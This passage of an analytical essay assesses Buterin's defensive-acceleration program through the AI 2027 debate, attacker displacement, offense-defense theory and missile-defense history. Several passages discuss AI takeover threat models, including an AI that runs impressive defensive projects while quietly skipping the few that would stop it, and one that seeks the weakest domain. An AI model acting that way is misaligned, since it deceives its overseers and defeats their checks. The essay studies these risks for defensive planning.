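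He made a similar argument about hacking. AI 2027 imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without security holes, he says, they can't be as powerful as the scenario claims. He expects flaws to survive only where it is hard to specify what people want, or where security matters too little to justify the effort.

He accepts that it is very difficult to get everyone an AI assistant that protects them from persuasion within a few years. But if the decisive events happen within one election cycle, he thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. Protecting this group is much easier than protecting a whole population, though an AI that had persuaded enough voters could get the politicians replaced.

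Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepted that a rival company with a loyal AI could foil any particular method of attack, including disease, if it prepared carefully. But he didn't expect such a rival to exist. He thought that by 2028 the leading companies would have merged with their competitors, partnered with them or driven them out of business. A company that took the time to make its AI loyal would probably fall more than three months behind, and in a fast race even a six-month gap might be fatal.

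The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months hardly matters when both a takeover and a nationwide building program take years. That is a good point about factories and armies, but a weaker one about disease. Releasing a virus takes far less construction than protecting every building from it, so construction delays hurt the defender more.

Kokotajlo also doubted that Buterin's countermeasures would be enough to win, because a country whose power grid could withstand superintelligent hacking would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

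Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether people would notice an AI that deliberately neglected defense. Davidson suggested asking the company's AI for its 50 best ideas for defensive technology, and asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo thought the AI could run many impressive defensive projects and skip the few that would stop it. Similarly, he said, OpenAI doesn't adopt reforms that its critics could list to limit its leaders' power, and people don't treat this as proof of bad intentions. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought a whole company pressing its AI for better defenses would be much harder to ignore than a few nonprofits pressing OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI.

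Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, raised an objection that doesn't depend on the scenario. People had become delusional after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He added that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defenses against the next disaster. The evidence on spending supports him. Early research in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories suggests that AI already had at least some of the needed ability, but that nobody had turned it into a tool people would use in time.

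Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, with dates, showing who builds the defenses. The request is fair because "the second-strongest AI" doesn't specify who owns that AI or why its owner would put filters in other people's buildings. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than his own story. He also said he thought 2027 was too early and that a longer timeline leaves more room for defense.

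Much of the argument depends on whether a capable and trustworthy AI would still exist outside the leading group. Defenses that people install before then don't depend on the answer, so installing filters, securing important software and storing food in the next few years is more urgent if Kokotajlo is right than if Buterin is.

### Domains that depend on one another

The table treats the domains separately, but a failure of defenses in one can stop those in another from working. In June 2024 criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. A similar attack in the first week of a pandemic could delay tests for infection.

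Distrust can do similar damage without a cyberattack. In the United States, the share of children starting kindergarten with both doses of measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, while a record 3.6% had an exemption from at least one required vaccine. Two doses protect about 97% of recipients. If measles has an R0 of 12, the low end of the usual estimates, each case in a community with the earlier coverage would infect about 0.9 others, so outbreaks would shrink. With the later coverage, each case would infect about 1.2 others, so outbreaks could grow. The country had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, its most in over 30 years. Misinformation is only part of the explanation, since missed appointments during Covid caused some of the decline and unvaccinated people often live near one another.

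Suppose a new vaccine stops 90% of transmission among the people who get it, 60% of people trust it enough to take it, and the booking and delivery software works for 90% of those. The vaccine would cut transmission by about 49%. Raising trust to 80% would increase that to 65%, while perfecting the vaccine would increase it only to 54%. In this case, a health agency may gain more from information defense than from better biology.

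Money spent on defending one domain can also help another to some extent, as long as someone builds the connection. Biological research needs data about people's health, and *d/acc* argues that people will share it more willingly if cryptography guarantees that researchers can use it for only one purpose. Community Notes and the opinion-mapping tool Pol.is use similar ideas to find agreement, and Buterin thinks such tools could also help people decide which defenses to fund.

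### Threats outside the four domains

Some dangers don't fit Buterin's list. One he raises himself is nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. He worries that it could be used as a weapon, and that whoever discovered it first could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. He told 80,000 Hours that competitors might stay close to each other if progress were smooth, but not if one discovery let whoever made it quickly make all the others.

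In his reply to AI 2027, he also sets aside the mosquito-sized killer drones that the scenario expects from 2029. He thinks it is easier to see how to defend against them than against a plague, though he doesn't say how. The mesh that protects hangars from today's drones would need much smaller holes to stop them.

Kokotajlo's account of how OpenBrain wins includes another threat that none of the domains covers. An AI could help its company buy, outsell or merge with every rival without hacking, infecting or deceiving anybody. Competition law might stop this, but air filters and secure software would not.

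In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, abramdemski argues that any such list of attacks will be incomplete, because a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. Showing that hacking, disease and persuasion are each difficult would therefore prove little. This argument is hard to test, and taken literally it would make every defense pointless. It is most convincing against defenses that work only on a specific attack. Stored food, backup power and clean air help against many attacks, including ones nobody has imagined, so possible surprises are a reason to favor them.

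People have often responded to new dangers in proportion to the threat, as they did with the ozone hole, and Nielsen sees defensive acceleration as a way to strengthen that response. But he worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. The program seems very sensible to him if no such technologies exist. If some do, he thinks the only safeguard may be for nobody to discover them, and defensive technology does nothing to prevent their discovery.

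Before they start, inventors could at least estimate how long a rival country would take to turn their invention into a weapon after learning of it, and how long a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda in the early 2000s would take. Moulange borrows these questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. An inventor who found that the terrorist group would need a few months would have a reason to stop, whichever domain the invention was meant to defend.

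## When some domains are hardened, do attackers move to the rest?

Cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.1% in three of Buterin's four domains lowers the total risk from 7.8% to 2.3% only if blocked attackers give up. They might move to the fourth domain instead, which researchers who study crime and terrorism call displacement, and this could cancel some or all of the gain.

Suppose four groups of attackers each work on a different domain, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Defenders then harden three of the domains, which cuts the chance there to 0.1%. The groups in those domains can stay or move some of their effort to the fourth, where they do as well as the group already there. The last column shows the results if the fourth domain was weaker from the start, with a 4% risk.

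| Effort that moves to the fourth domain | Total yearly risk, fourth domain at 2% | Total yearly risk, fourth domain at 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any hardening | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| None | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Half | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.8% | 15.1% |

If the fourth domain is no weaker than the others used to be, displacement can at worst bring the risk back to where it started. If it is weaker, hardening the others can backfire. Let $p$ be the old risk in the hardened domains, $h$ their new risk, and $q$ the risk in the open one. A group that moves a share $s$ of its effort has roughly an $sq + (1-s)h$ chance of success, so hardening leaves the world less safe when

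$$s > \frac{p-h}{q-h}.$$

With the fourth domain at 4%, the threshold is 49%. At 10%, it is only 19%.

These figures assume that the attackers' total effort stays the same, that every catastrophe is equally bad, and that attackers lose nothing by switching domains. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the fourth domain is at 2% and groups that move there are only half as good at the new work, the total risk is 4.9% even if all of them move.

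### Who would switch

In the 4% case, three groups are attacking domains where they have a 2% chance, although a domain with twice the chance is open to them. An attacker who cared only about causing as much harm as possible would already be attacking that fourth domain. If all four groups were like that, the total risk would be 15.1% whether or not defenders hardened the other three domains. Only work on the fourth domain would help. Cutting its risk to 0.1% would send all four groups to the 2% domains and bring the total down to 7.8%.

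Hardening some domains makes things worse only if it pushes attackers into the weakest domain, which they had been avoiding for some other reason. A criminal gang may prefer hacking because it pays, and a separatist group may avoid plague because it would kill the group's own supporters. More secure software wouldn't change either reason. It would matter more to a group that had learned one method and never looked for another, or that found two methods almost equally appealing.

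An attacker who has to use his second choice usually gets less of what he wants. But if he wants something other than to do as much harm as possible, his second choice can harm the public more than his first would have.

### After the metal detectors

Airport security is the best-documented example. In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors to stop hijackers from bringing weapons aboard. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined this and five other policies, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modeled each type of attack from the recent history of all the types, then looked for shifts after each policy began to see whether a fall in one type came with a rise in another.

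After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but assassinations rose, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. Strengthening embassies led in the long run to fewer sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves inside with hostages, but more assassinations. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes a similar shift in location, with fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more on American diplomats outside them.

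CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, summarizes a review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6.25 per unit of time and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant, which is compatible with full displacement or with a modest net benefit that five studies couldn't detect. Four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988, so they were probably counting many of the same attacks. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources* reports that Enders, who worked there, found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex operations, with no change in the total number of incidents.

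The switch also seems to have hurt more people. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, terrorists mostly turned to kidnapping, which caused more casualties than hijacking in the 1970s. Both methods could win the ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity that the hijackers wanted. This resembles the 4% case in the table, because attackers with a goal other than harm had been using the less harmful method until defenders blocked it.

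But casualty averages from the 1970s are a poor guide to how many people a method of attack can kill at worst. The hijackings of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, about as many as all international terrorism had killed from 1988 to 2000, according to Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003). Even if attackers replace every ordinary attack a defense stops with one of another kind, the defense could still be worth having if it blocks a method capable of catastrophe.

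The hijackers also adapted. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a revival of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, when some hijackers used plastic guns that the detectors missed and others threatened to set fire to bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. Attackers had taken about five years to find ways around the detectors, and defenders then had to improve the screening.

Some of the changes after 1973 probably had other causes. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which discouraged people who were hijacking planes to get to Cuba. Those people had little reason to take up kidnapping instead, so the fall in hijackings was partly a real gain. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) use the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to argue that groups also choose their methods in response to public opinion and competition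 from other groups. A rise in kidnappings after a new security measure is therefore weak evidence by itself that the measure caused it.

Attacks may also move between countries. Sandler reports no international terrorist attacks on American soil in 1998 or 2000, but 111 and 200 attacks on American interests elsewhere in those years. This doesn't prove that security at home pushed the attacks overseas, because Americans abroad may always have been easier targets. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite research that found a shift from richer to poorer countries after the security upgrades that followed September 11.

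Even a selfish country gains little from diverting an attack to a less protected country if the weapon is a contagious disease. Unlike the damage from a bomb, the disease can spread to the protected country within weeks.

### When crime doesn't move

Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. The 102 evaluations with some information about side effects contained 574 separate checks for them. Crime appeared to move in 26% of the checks, while in 27% it also fell in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover. Criminologists call this second effect a diffusion of benefits, and one explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends.

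These percentages are shares of the checks researchers made, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. Only 13 of the studies allowed a comparison between the crimes that moved and the crimes prevented, and in those, fewer crimes tended to move than were prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and warns that many of the original studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. An evaluation that looks only at neighboring streets can also miss a burglar who moves across town or takes up fraud.

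A later review of police operations aimed at particular places, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit.

The crime studies and the airport studies may both be right, because the offenders differ. Many burglars take opportunities close to home, and may do nothing if those disappear. A terrorist group still has its members, money and cause after defenders close off a target, so the airport studies are a better guide to its behavior. But hijackers who turned to kidnapping were still taking hostages for much the same purposes, whereas a gang of hackers would need years of training and a laboratory to turn to engineered disease, and most gangs would see no profit in it.

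When defenses improve, attackers are probably much more likely to change methods within a domain than to move to another domain. Russia's growing use of jet-powered Shaheds, for example, is a shift from one kind of physical attack to another. A large state could move between domains more easily than a gang, since it already employs hackers, weapons scientists and propagandists and can shift money among them.

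AI agents could switch domains more easily than other attackers, because the same model might be able to write exploits and answer questions about viruses, and its operator wouldn't have to train anyone. The operator would still need access to a laboratory to make a virus. But an agent could test thousands of targets cheaply, so it would be less likely than a burglar to mistakenly avoid an unprotected one. The crime studies therefore offer little reassurance about AI agents, which may also move faster than the airport studies suggest. An AI trying to take over would presumably look for the weakest domain from the start, like the attacker who cares only about harm.

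### How attackers divide their effort

The table assumes that a group's chance of success is proportional to its effort. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model of terrorism assumes diminishing returns instead, which makes displacement less damaging. In the model, a terrorist group divides limited resources between two countries so that the last unit used in each brings the same payoff. If one country hardens its targets, a unit used there brings a smaller payoff, so the group moves some resources to the other.

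Suppose the group has 100 units of resources, and the number of attacks it can carry out in each country is the square root of the units it spends there. It spends 50 units in each country and carries out about 7.1 attacks in each, or 14.1 in total. Country A then finds a way to stop half of the attacks against it. The group's best response is to spend 20 units there and 80 in country B. A now suffers about 2.2 attacks and B 8.9, or 11.2 in total. If the group had still spent 50 units in each country, the total would have been 10.6, so displacement cancels only about a sixth of the reduction in attacks.

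But B now suffers a quarter more attacks, so it has a reason to harden its own targets. That pushes attackers back toward A, and both countries can end up overspending, which Sandler calls a deterrence race.

Governments can instead try to shrink the group's resources, for example by arresting its members or cutting off its money. Reducing its 100 units to 64 would bring the total to 11.3 attacks, about the same as A's defense achieved, and both countries would benefit. But each country may hope the other will do the work. Using force can also provoke revenge. After American planes bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months but were back to their usual level in about a year.

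Defensive acceleration offers little help with arrests and raids, which need a government, because Buterin wants protection that doesn't depend on one. Displacement is therefore a greater concern for his program than for a government that can pursue attackers directly.

### Which domain gets the next dollar

Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) analyzes how a defender should divide a budget when the attacker chooses targets strategically. In the simplest case, protecting one target does not protect the others. The defender should then spend on the target most attractive to the attacker until it is only as attractive as the next one, then spend on both until they are as attractive as a third, and so on.

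Suppose a domain's attractiveness to attackers is the expected number of deaths from an attack there, taking into account the chance that it fails. A defender has \$30 billion to spend, and each billion spent on a domain lowers that number by 1,000. The starting numbers are made up.

| Domain | Expected deaths with no new spending | After \$7.5 billion for each domain | After leveling | Spending under leveling |
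| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 40,000 | 32,500 | 15,000 | \$25 billion |
| Cyber | 20,000 | 12,500 | 15,000 | \$5 billion |
| Physical | 12,000 | 4,500 | 12,000 | nothing |
| Information | 8,000 | 500 | 8,000 | nothing |

An attacker who picks the deadliest domain would cause 32,500 expected deaths if the defender had split the money evenly, but 15,000 if the defender had leveled the domains. If each domain had its own attackers who never moved, both plans would result in 50,000 expected deaths across the four domains. In this example, leveling is therefore no worse than an even split if displacement turns out to be rare.

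Even so, there are two reasons to spread the money more widely than the table suggests. The first billion dollars spent in a neglected domain often achieves more than the twenty-fifth in a well-funded one. Attackers may also not be active in the deadliest domain. If almost nobody can carry out a biological attack, spending \$25 billion to stop one would be wasteful, even though such an attack would be terrible.

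If some parts of a system start out weaker than others, a defender who wants to strengthen the weakest has to spend unequally. Varian's result that a weakest-link system calls for equal effort from everyone doesn't justify an even split in this case, because his model assumes that the same effort gives every part the same protection.

A defender can also be wrong about which domain is deadliest. If this one confused the biological and cyber figures, it would spend \$25 billion on cyber defense and \$5 billion on biology, and a biological attack would still cause 35,000 expected deaths. That is slightly more than the 32,500 from an even split, but leveling with the correct figures would cut the number to 15,000. With these numbers, leveling leads to fewer expected deaths than an even split against a harm-seeking attacker if the defender is more than 12.5% sure of its ranking and the only likely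 mistake is swapping those two domains.

Leveling also helps when defenders don't know what the attacker wants. For such cases, Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, suggests a minimax rule, which means choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. After leveling, no attack in the example causes more than 15,000 expected deaths, whichever domain the attacker prefers.

Powell's second case adds defenses that protect every site at once, such as intelligence work. Once expected deaths are equal in biology and cyber, lowering both by 1,000 costs \$2 billion. A measure that lowered expected deaths by 1,000 in all four domains for \$1.5 billion would be a better buy. If expected deaths were equal in all four, such a measure would be worth up to \$4 billion. Among the defenses Buterin discusses, stored food and backup power come closest to protecting every domain at once.

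In another of his cases, a public health system faces both a strategic threat, bioterrorism, and a nonstrategic one, natural outbreaks. A terrorist can respond to clean air by choosing a different weapon, but clean air also protects against flu, which doesn't adapt in that way. The defender therefore has a reason to spend more on biological defense than leveling alone would suggest.

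## Does partial hardening make conflict between rivals less likely?

Since the late 1970s, many political scientists have argued that rival states are more likely to stay at peace if defending costs less than attacking, and if each side's weapons show whether it is preparing to attack. This is the core of offense-defense theory. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones calls it a collection of hypotheses rather than a theory in the strict sense.

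The cost of defending matters because of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms itself to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe. Suppose the offense-defense balance is 3, so that a dollar of defense offsets three dollars of attack. If one state buys \$900 million of new weapons, its rival needs to spend \$300 million to feel as safe as before. Even if the first state sees that purchase as a threat, it can answer with \$100 million. Each response is smaller than the last, and the two states' new spending totals about \$1.35 billion. If the balance is 0.5, the rival needs \$1.8 billion and the first state then needs \$3.6 billion, so the race continues until one of them runs out of money or attacks.

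An arms race need not start if the weapons are visibly defensive. A fort can't cross a border, so two neighbors can both build forts without alarming each other. Governments have sometimes tried to create this situation by treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on its islands in the western Pacific. Japan's fleet was then too small to threaten America, and America lacked the bases to attack Japan. The arrangement lasted until Japan let it lapse at the end of 1936. Cheap defense helps two states that want to be left alone, but it does less to restrain a state that wants to conquer territory.

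Leaders are also bad at judging whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914 many European generals believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns stopped their armies for years. Having learned from that war how strong defenders could be, France and Britain stayed mostly behind their fortifications in 1939 while Germany conquered Poland. In 1940 German tanks broke through into France within days. Stephen Biddle, writing for Good Authority in April 2022, argued that skill, determination and tactics matter more than the mix of weapons.

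Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any measurable balance affects the likelihood of war. He contrasts defensive realists, who think a state's military posture can reveal its intentions, with offensive realists, who think aggressors have too much reason to disguise theirs.

The balance can also change with the size of the armies. Suppose a mountain border has ten passes, each wide enough for 9,000 attackers, and one defender in a pass can hold off three attackers. An attacker with 9,000 soldiers can choose any pass, so the defender needs 3,000 in each, or 30,000 in total, and the balance is 0.3 attackers per defender. An attacker with 90,000 soldiers can fill every pass, but the same 30,000 defenders can hold them off, so the balance is 3. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) found this pattern in simple models of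 ground invasions and in a model of software flaws. Guarding only five of the ten passes would do little to stop an attacker who knows which five are guarded.

### Two balances for every pair

In the 2026 essay that called Buterin's idea the canonical case for defensive technology, the blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between attack and defense to shift. Two of the three fictitious countries in its example are Countryland, which has exposed plains, and Nationplace, which has mountains. Taking half of Nationplace would cost Countryland \$3 for every \$1 that Nationplace spends on stopping it, which favors defense. But Nationplace has built its army for attack, so taking half of Countryland would cost it only \$1 for every \$6 that Countryland spends on defense, which favors attack.

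Multiplying the two gives what the essay calls the compound balance:

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Because the result is below 1, the essay concludes that both countries have an incentive to attack, even though one of them is very hard to invade.

Suppose each country's forces can both attack and defend, and let $x$ be Countryland's military spending as a multiple of Nationplace's. If Countryland is safe only when $x$ is at least 6, and Nationplace is safe only when $x$ is at most 3, then no value of $x$ makes both safe, and at least one will always want more weapons. More generally, let each country's balance be the largest multiple of its own spending that its rival can spend while it remains safe. If the two balances are $b_1$ and $b_2$, both countries can be safe at once only if $b_1 b_2 \geq 1$. In this example the balances are 1/6 and 3, so their product is only 1/2.

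The essay's further claim, that both countries would rather attack, doesn't follow. Suppose Countryland would pay \$30 billion to attack and Nationplace \$10 billion to stop it, while Nationplace would pay \$20 billion to attack and Countryland \$120 billion to stop it. The balances are still 3:1 and 1:6. For Countryland, attacking is much cheaper than defending, but for Nationplace it is twice as expensive. A product below 1 guarantees only that attacking is cheaper than defending for at least one of the two. One country's preference for attacking may be enough to start a war, especially if the other country knows about it.

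The calculation also leaves out what either country would gain from war. The United States could probably invade Canada for far less money than Canada would need to stop it, yet hardly anyone plans for that war.

### A wall that helps a third country

Countryland now builds fortifications that raise its balance as a defender from 1:6 to 1:1. The product of the two countries' balances rises to 3, and both can be safe if Countryland spends between one and three times as much as Nationplace.

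But the wall also runs along the border with Stateground, which has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon. Stateground has never used it because it could not afford to protect its own people if the disease came back across the border. The wall would keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground could release it more safely. In the essay, the compound balance between the two countries falls to 1:50.

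This step depends on how well a wall contains a disease. If the wall stopped 99% of travelers and the outbreak doubled every three days, the wall would delay Stateground's epidemic by only about 20 days. The Course Correct acknowledges that the problem may disappear if people can still move between the two countries.

A secret vaccine would be more dangerous than a wall, because it would protect the attacker's population and leave the victim's exposed. Buterin wants vaccines whose recipes anyone can use, which would protect the victim too. So the story is a stronger warning against defenses that one side keeps to itself than against clean air or open vaccines.

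Real fortifications have also endangered third countries. According to Winston Churchill's memoirs, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realize that France couldn't invade Germany, and would change their foreign policies. Germany annexed Austria in 1938. When it attacked Poland in 1939, France, which had promised to help the Poles, made only a short advance toward the German fortifications. Those fortifications helped free the German army to attack Poland.

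### Averages and worst pairs

To judge the whole system of three countries, the essay takes the geometric mean of the two compound balances:

$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.02} \approx 0.24$$

This ratio is about 1:4, so the system favors attack even though the wall worked against Nationplace. As alternatives to averaging, The Course Correct suggests weighting each conflict by the harm it would do, or watching for any pair that becomes dangerous enough for a hostile AI to exploit.

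Averaging is a poor choice because it can hide one deadly pair among several peaceful ones. With four pairs at 3:1 and one at 1:50, the geometric mean is about 1.1, so the system counts as defense-dominant even though Stateground is as dangerous as before. Looking only at the worst pair avoids that mistake, but that pair could be the United States and Canada, which are unlikely to fight. It would also ignore the protection the wall provided against Nationplace.

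Weighting by harm handles both problems. Suppose a war with Nationplace would kill a million people and Stateground's plague would kill 50 million. The yearly chances in the table are made up.

| | Chance of war with Nationplace | Chance of plague | Chance of either | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the wall | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 60,000 |
| After the wall | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 152,000 |

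The wall makes conflict less than half as likely but still more than doubles the expected deaths. Increasing the chance of plague from 0.1% to 0.116% would be enough to cancel the wall's benefit. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a government in Countryland's position would have to base its decision on whether the wall gives any rival a new reason to use its worst weapon.

### Shields against missiles

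Missile defense is the best historical test of these ideas. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Fear of retaliation kept both from attacking, so anything that weakened retaliation, including missile defense, looked like preparation for an attack.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 90. If the other launches everything, 910 warheads get through, so the shield makes little difference. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop 90 of the remaining 100. The shield therefore shifts one of the two balances slightly, by making its owner a little harder to attack, but could shift the other a lot, by making it much less dangerous for the owner to attack first.

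The rival's obvious response is to build more warheads. The United States had already developed missiles that carry several warheads, partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two governments agreed to leave most of their populations undefended. Each could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, a few months after it became operational.

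The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed one reason to build more warheads, but the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing through the 1970s. A companion agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program meant to make nuclear missiles useless. Some supporters say it helped end the Cold War by drawing the Soviet Union into a race it couldn't afford. The researcher Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents and concluded in 2017 that the Soviet Union avoided such a race by concentrating on cheaper ways to defeat a shield, including new missiles and anti-satellite weapons. He also found that the program made arms control harder.

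At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts to their arsenals. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defense program to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. A few months later Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the program as a condition for removing medium-range missiles, and the two men signed a treaty on those missiles in 1987. The United States never built the shield, so it affected the talks only through what each side expected it to become.

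The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, saying it needed defenses against terrorists and states such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin had called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and the month before the withdrawal the two countries had signed a treaty to cut their deployed strategic warheads by more than half. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a maneuvering warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described them as answers to American missile defense. The United States then had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack.

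China had more to fear from a small shield because it had far fewer missiles. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2002, to over 600 warheads, but its growing wealth and the dispute over Taiwan could explain much of the increase. Some of Russia's new weapons grew out of Soviet projects that began before the withdrawal.

The Course Correct uses missile defense to show that a defensive technology can be destabilizing. The history supports this claim for arms races, since rivals repeatedly built weapons to beat shields that could not yet stop them. It is much weaker evidence about war, because no nuclear war occurred with or without the treaty. The orbiting shield that CBO priced at \$1.2 trillion would be a harder test, since a rival would have more reason to believe it might work.

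### Striking before the window closes

A rival that fears a future shield might attack before anyone finishes it. Suppose a war now would cost the rival $K$, and that after the shield is complete, the rival expects to lose $L$ with probability $q$, through an attack or through threats it can no longer resist. Attacking now looks better if

$$qL > K.$$

If the rival would lose 40 in a war and 100 in the later loss, it waits as long as it puts the probability of the later loss, $q$, below 40%. A shield that raises the rival's estimate of $q$ from 10% to 50% would lead it to go to war, even if the shield's owner has no intention of attacking.

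Japan faced a similar calculation in 1941. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding program, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet that year to about 30% by 1944. An American oil embargo was also forcing Japan to use up its reserves. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. It was already at war in China and wanted an empire, so American shipbuilding doesn't fully explain the war, but it helps explain why Japan attacked when it did.

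Other governments have considered early strikes and held back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, both countries acquired nuclear weapons, and the feared catastrophe did not follow.

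The transition could be more dangerous than either the starting point or the goal. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts toward offense, their welfare falls and then rises again. If that is right, two rivals who start where attack is very easy would become worse off before they became better off. This gives a formal reason for the rocky path that Buterin conceded to Wiblin, although the model covers the states' welfare, including what they spend on arms, and not whether a war would be survivable.

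AI could make a window close faster. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but that if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose two AI programs start at levels of 1.1 and 1, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its level. After 0.9 units of time they have reached 110 and 10, so the leader has gone from 10% ahead to 11 times its rival's level. A government that expected this would have very little time to respond after noticing the gap.

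Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can deter each other from seeking a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend measures such as clear rules about escalation and locating data centers far from cities.

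This kind of deterrence conflicts with defensive acceleration because it works only if data centers are easy to attack. If one country secured its data centers first, its rivals would lose their main threat, and they might carry it out while they still could. The 1972 treaty was based on the same reasoning. But if a rival's spies can sabotage a data center, criminals may also be able to steal from it, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the parameters of powerful models away from terrorists. That would require security that stops gangs but not a superpower, which may be possible but would be hard to maintain as AI makes gangs more capable.

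A smaller window of vulnerability closed in early 2021, when Microsoft patched flaws in its Exchange email software. Hackers had been using them against selected targets while the flaws were still unknown to the public. In the days around the release of the patches, they and others broke into tens of thousands of servers. An attacker has little reason to save a flaw that is about to become useless. Governments that stockpile software flaws would likewise have an incentive to use them if a major hardening program were about to find them.

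Partial hardening is more likely to provoke conflict in some of Buterin's domains than in others. A country that filters its air takes almost nothing from its rivals, and they can copy the filters. Better corrections on social media threaten propagandists, who are unlikely to start a war over them. Missile shields and secure data centers are riskier because they can take away a rival's means of deterring an attack. Defenders could reduce that risk by sharing the defense or by hardening both sides at the same pace, but it is hard to make such an offer believable, as Reagan found when Gorbachev dismissed his offer to share missile defenses.

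### A protector who stays

If conflict between rivals becomes too dangerous, people may accept a ruler who promises to end it, and Buterin fears that this ruler would keep power permanently. In *d/acc* he cites a hypothetical future in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. In his interview he imagined people responding to the danger of AI by giving all power to one organization, creating a Big Brother that nobody could escape.

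In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a hostile AI has to win a domain that is sufficient for takeover. An actor offering protection may need less, since people who are frightened enough might hand it power without a fight. A weakly defended domain doesn't have to be fatal for this to happen, as long as enough people believe it is.

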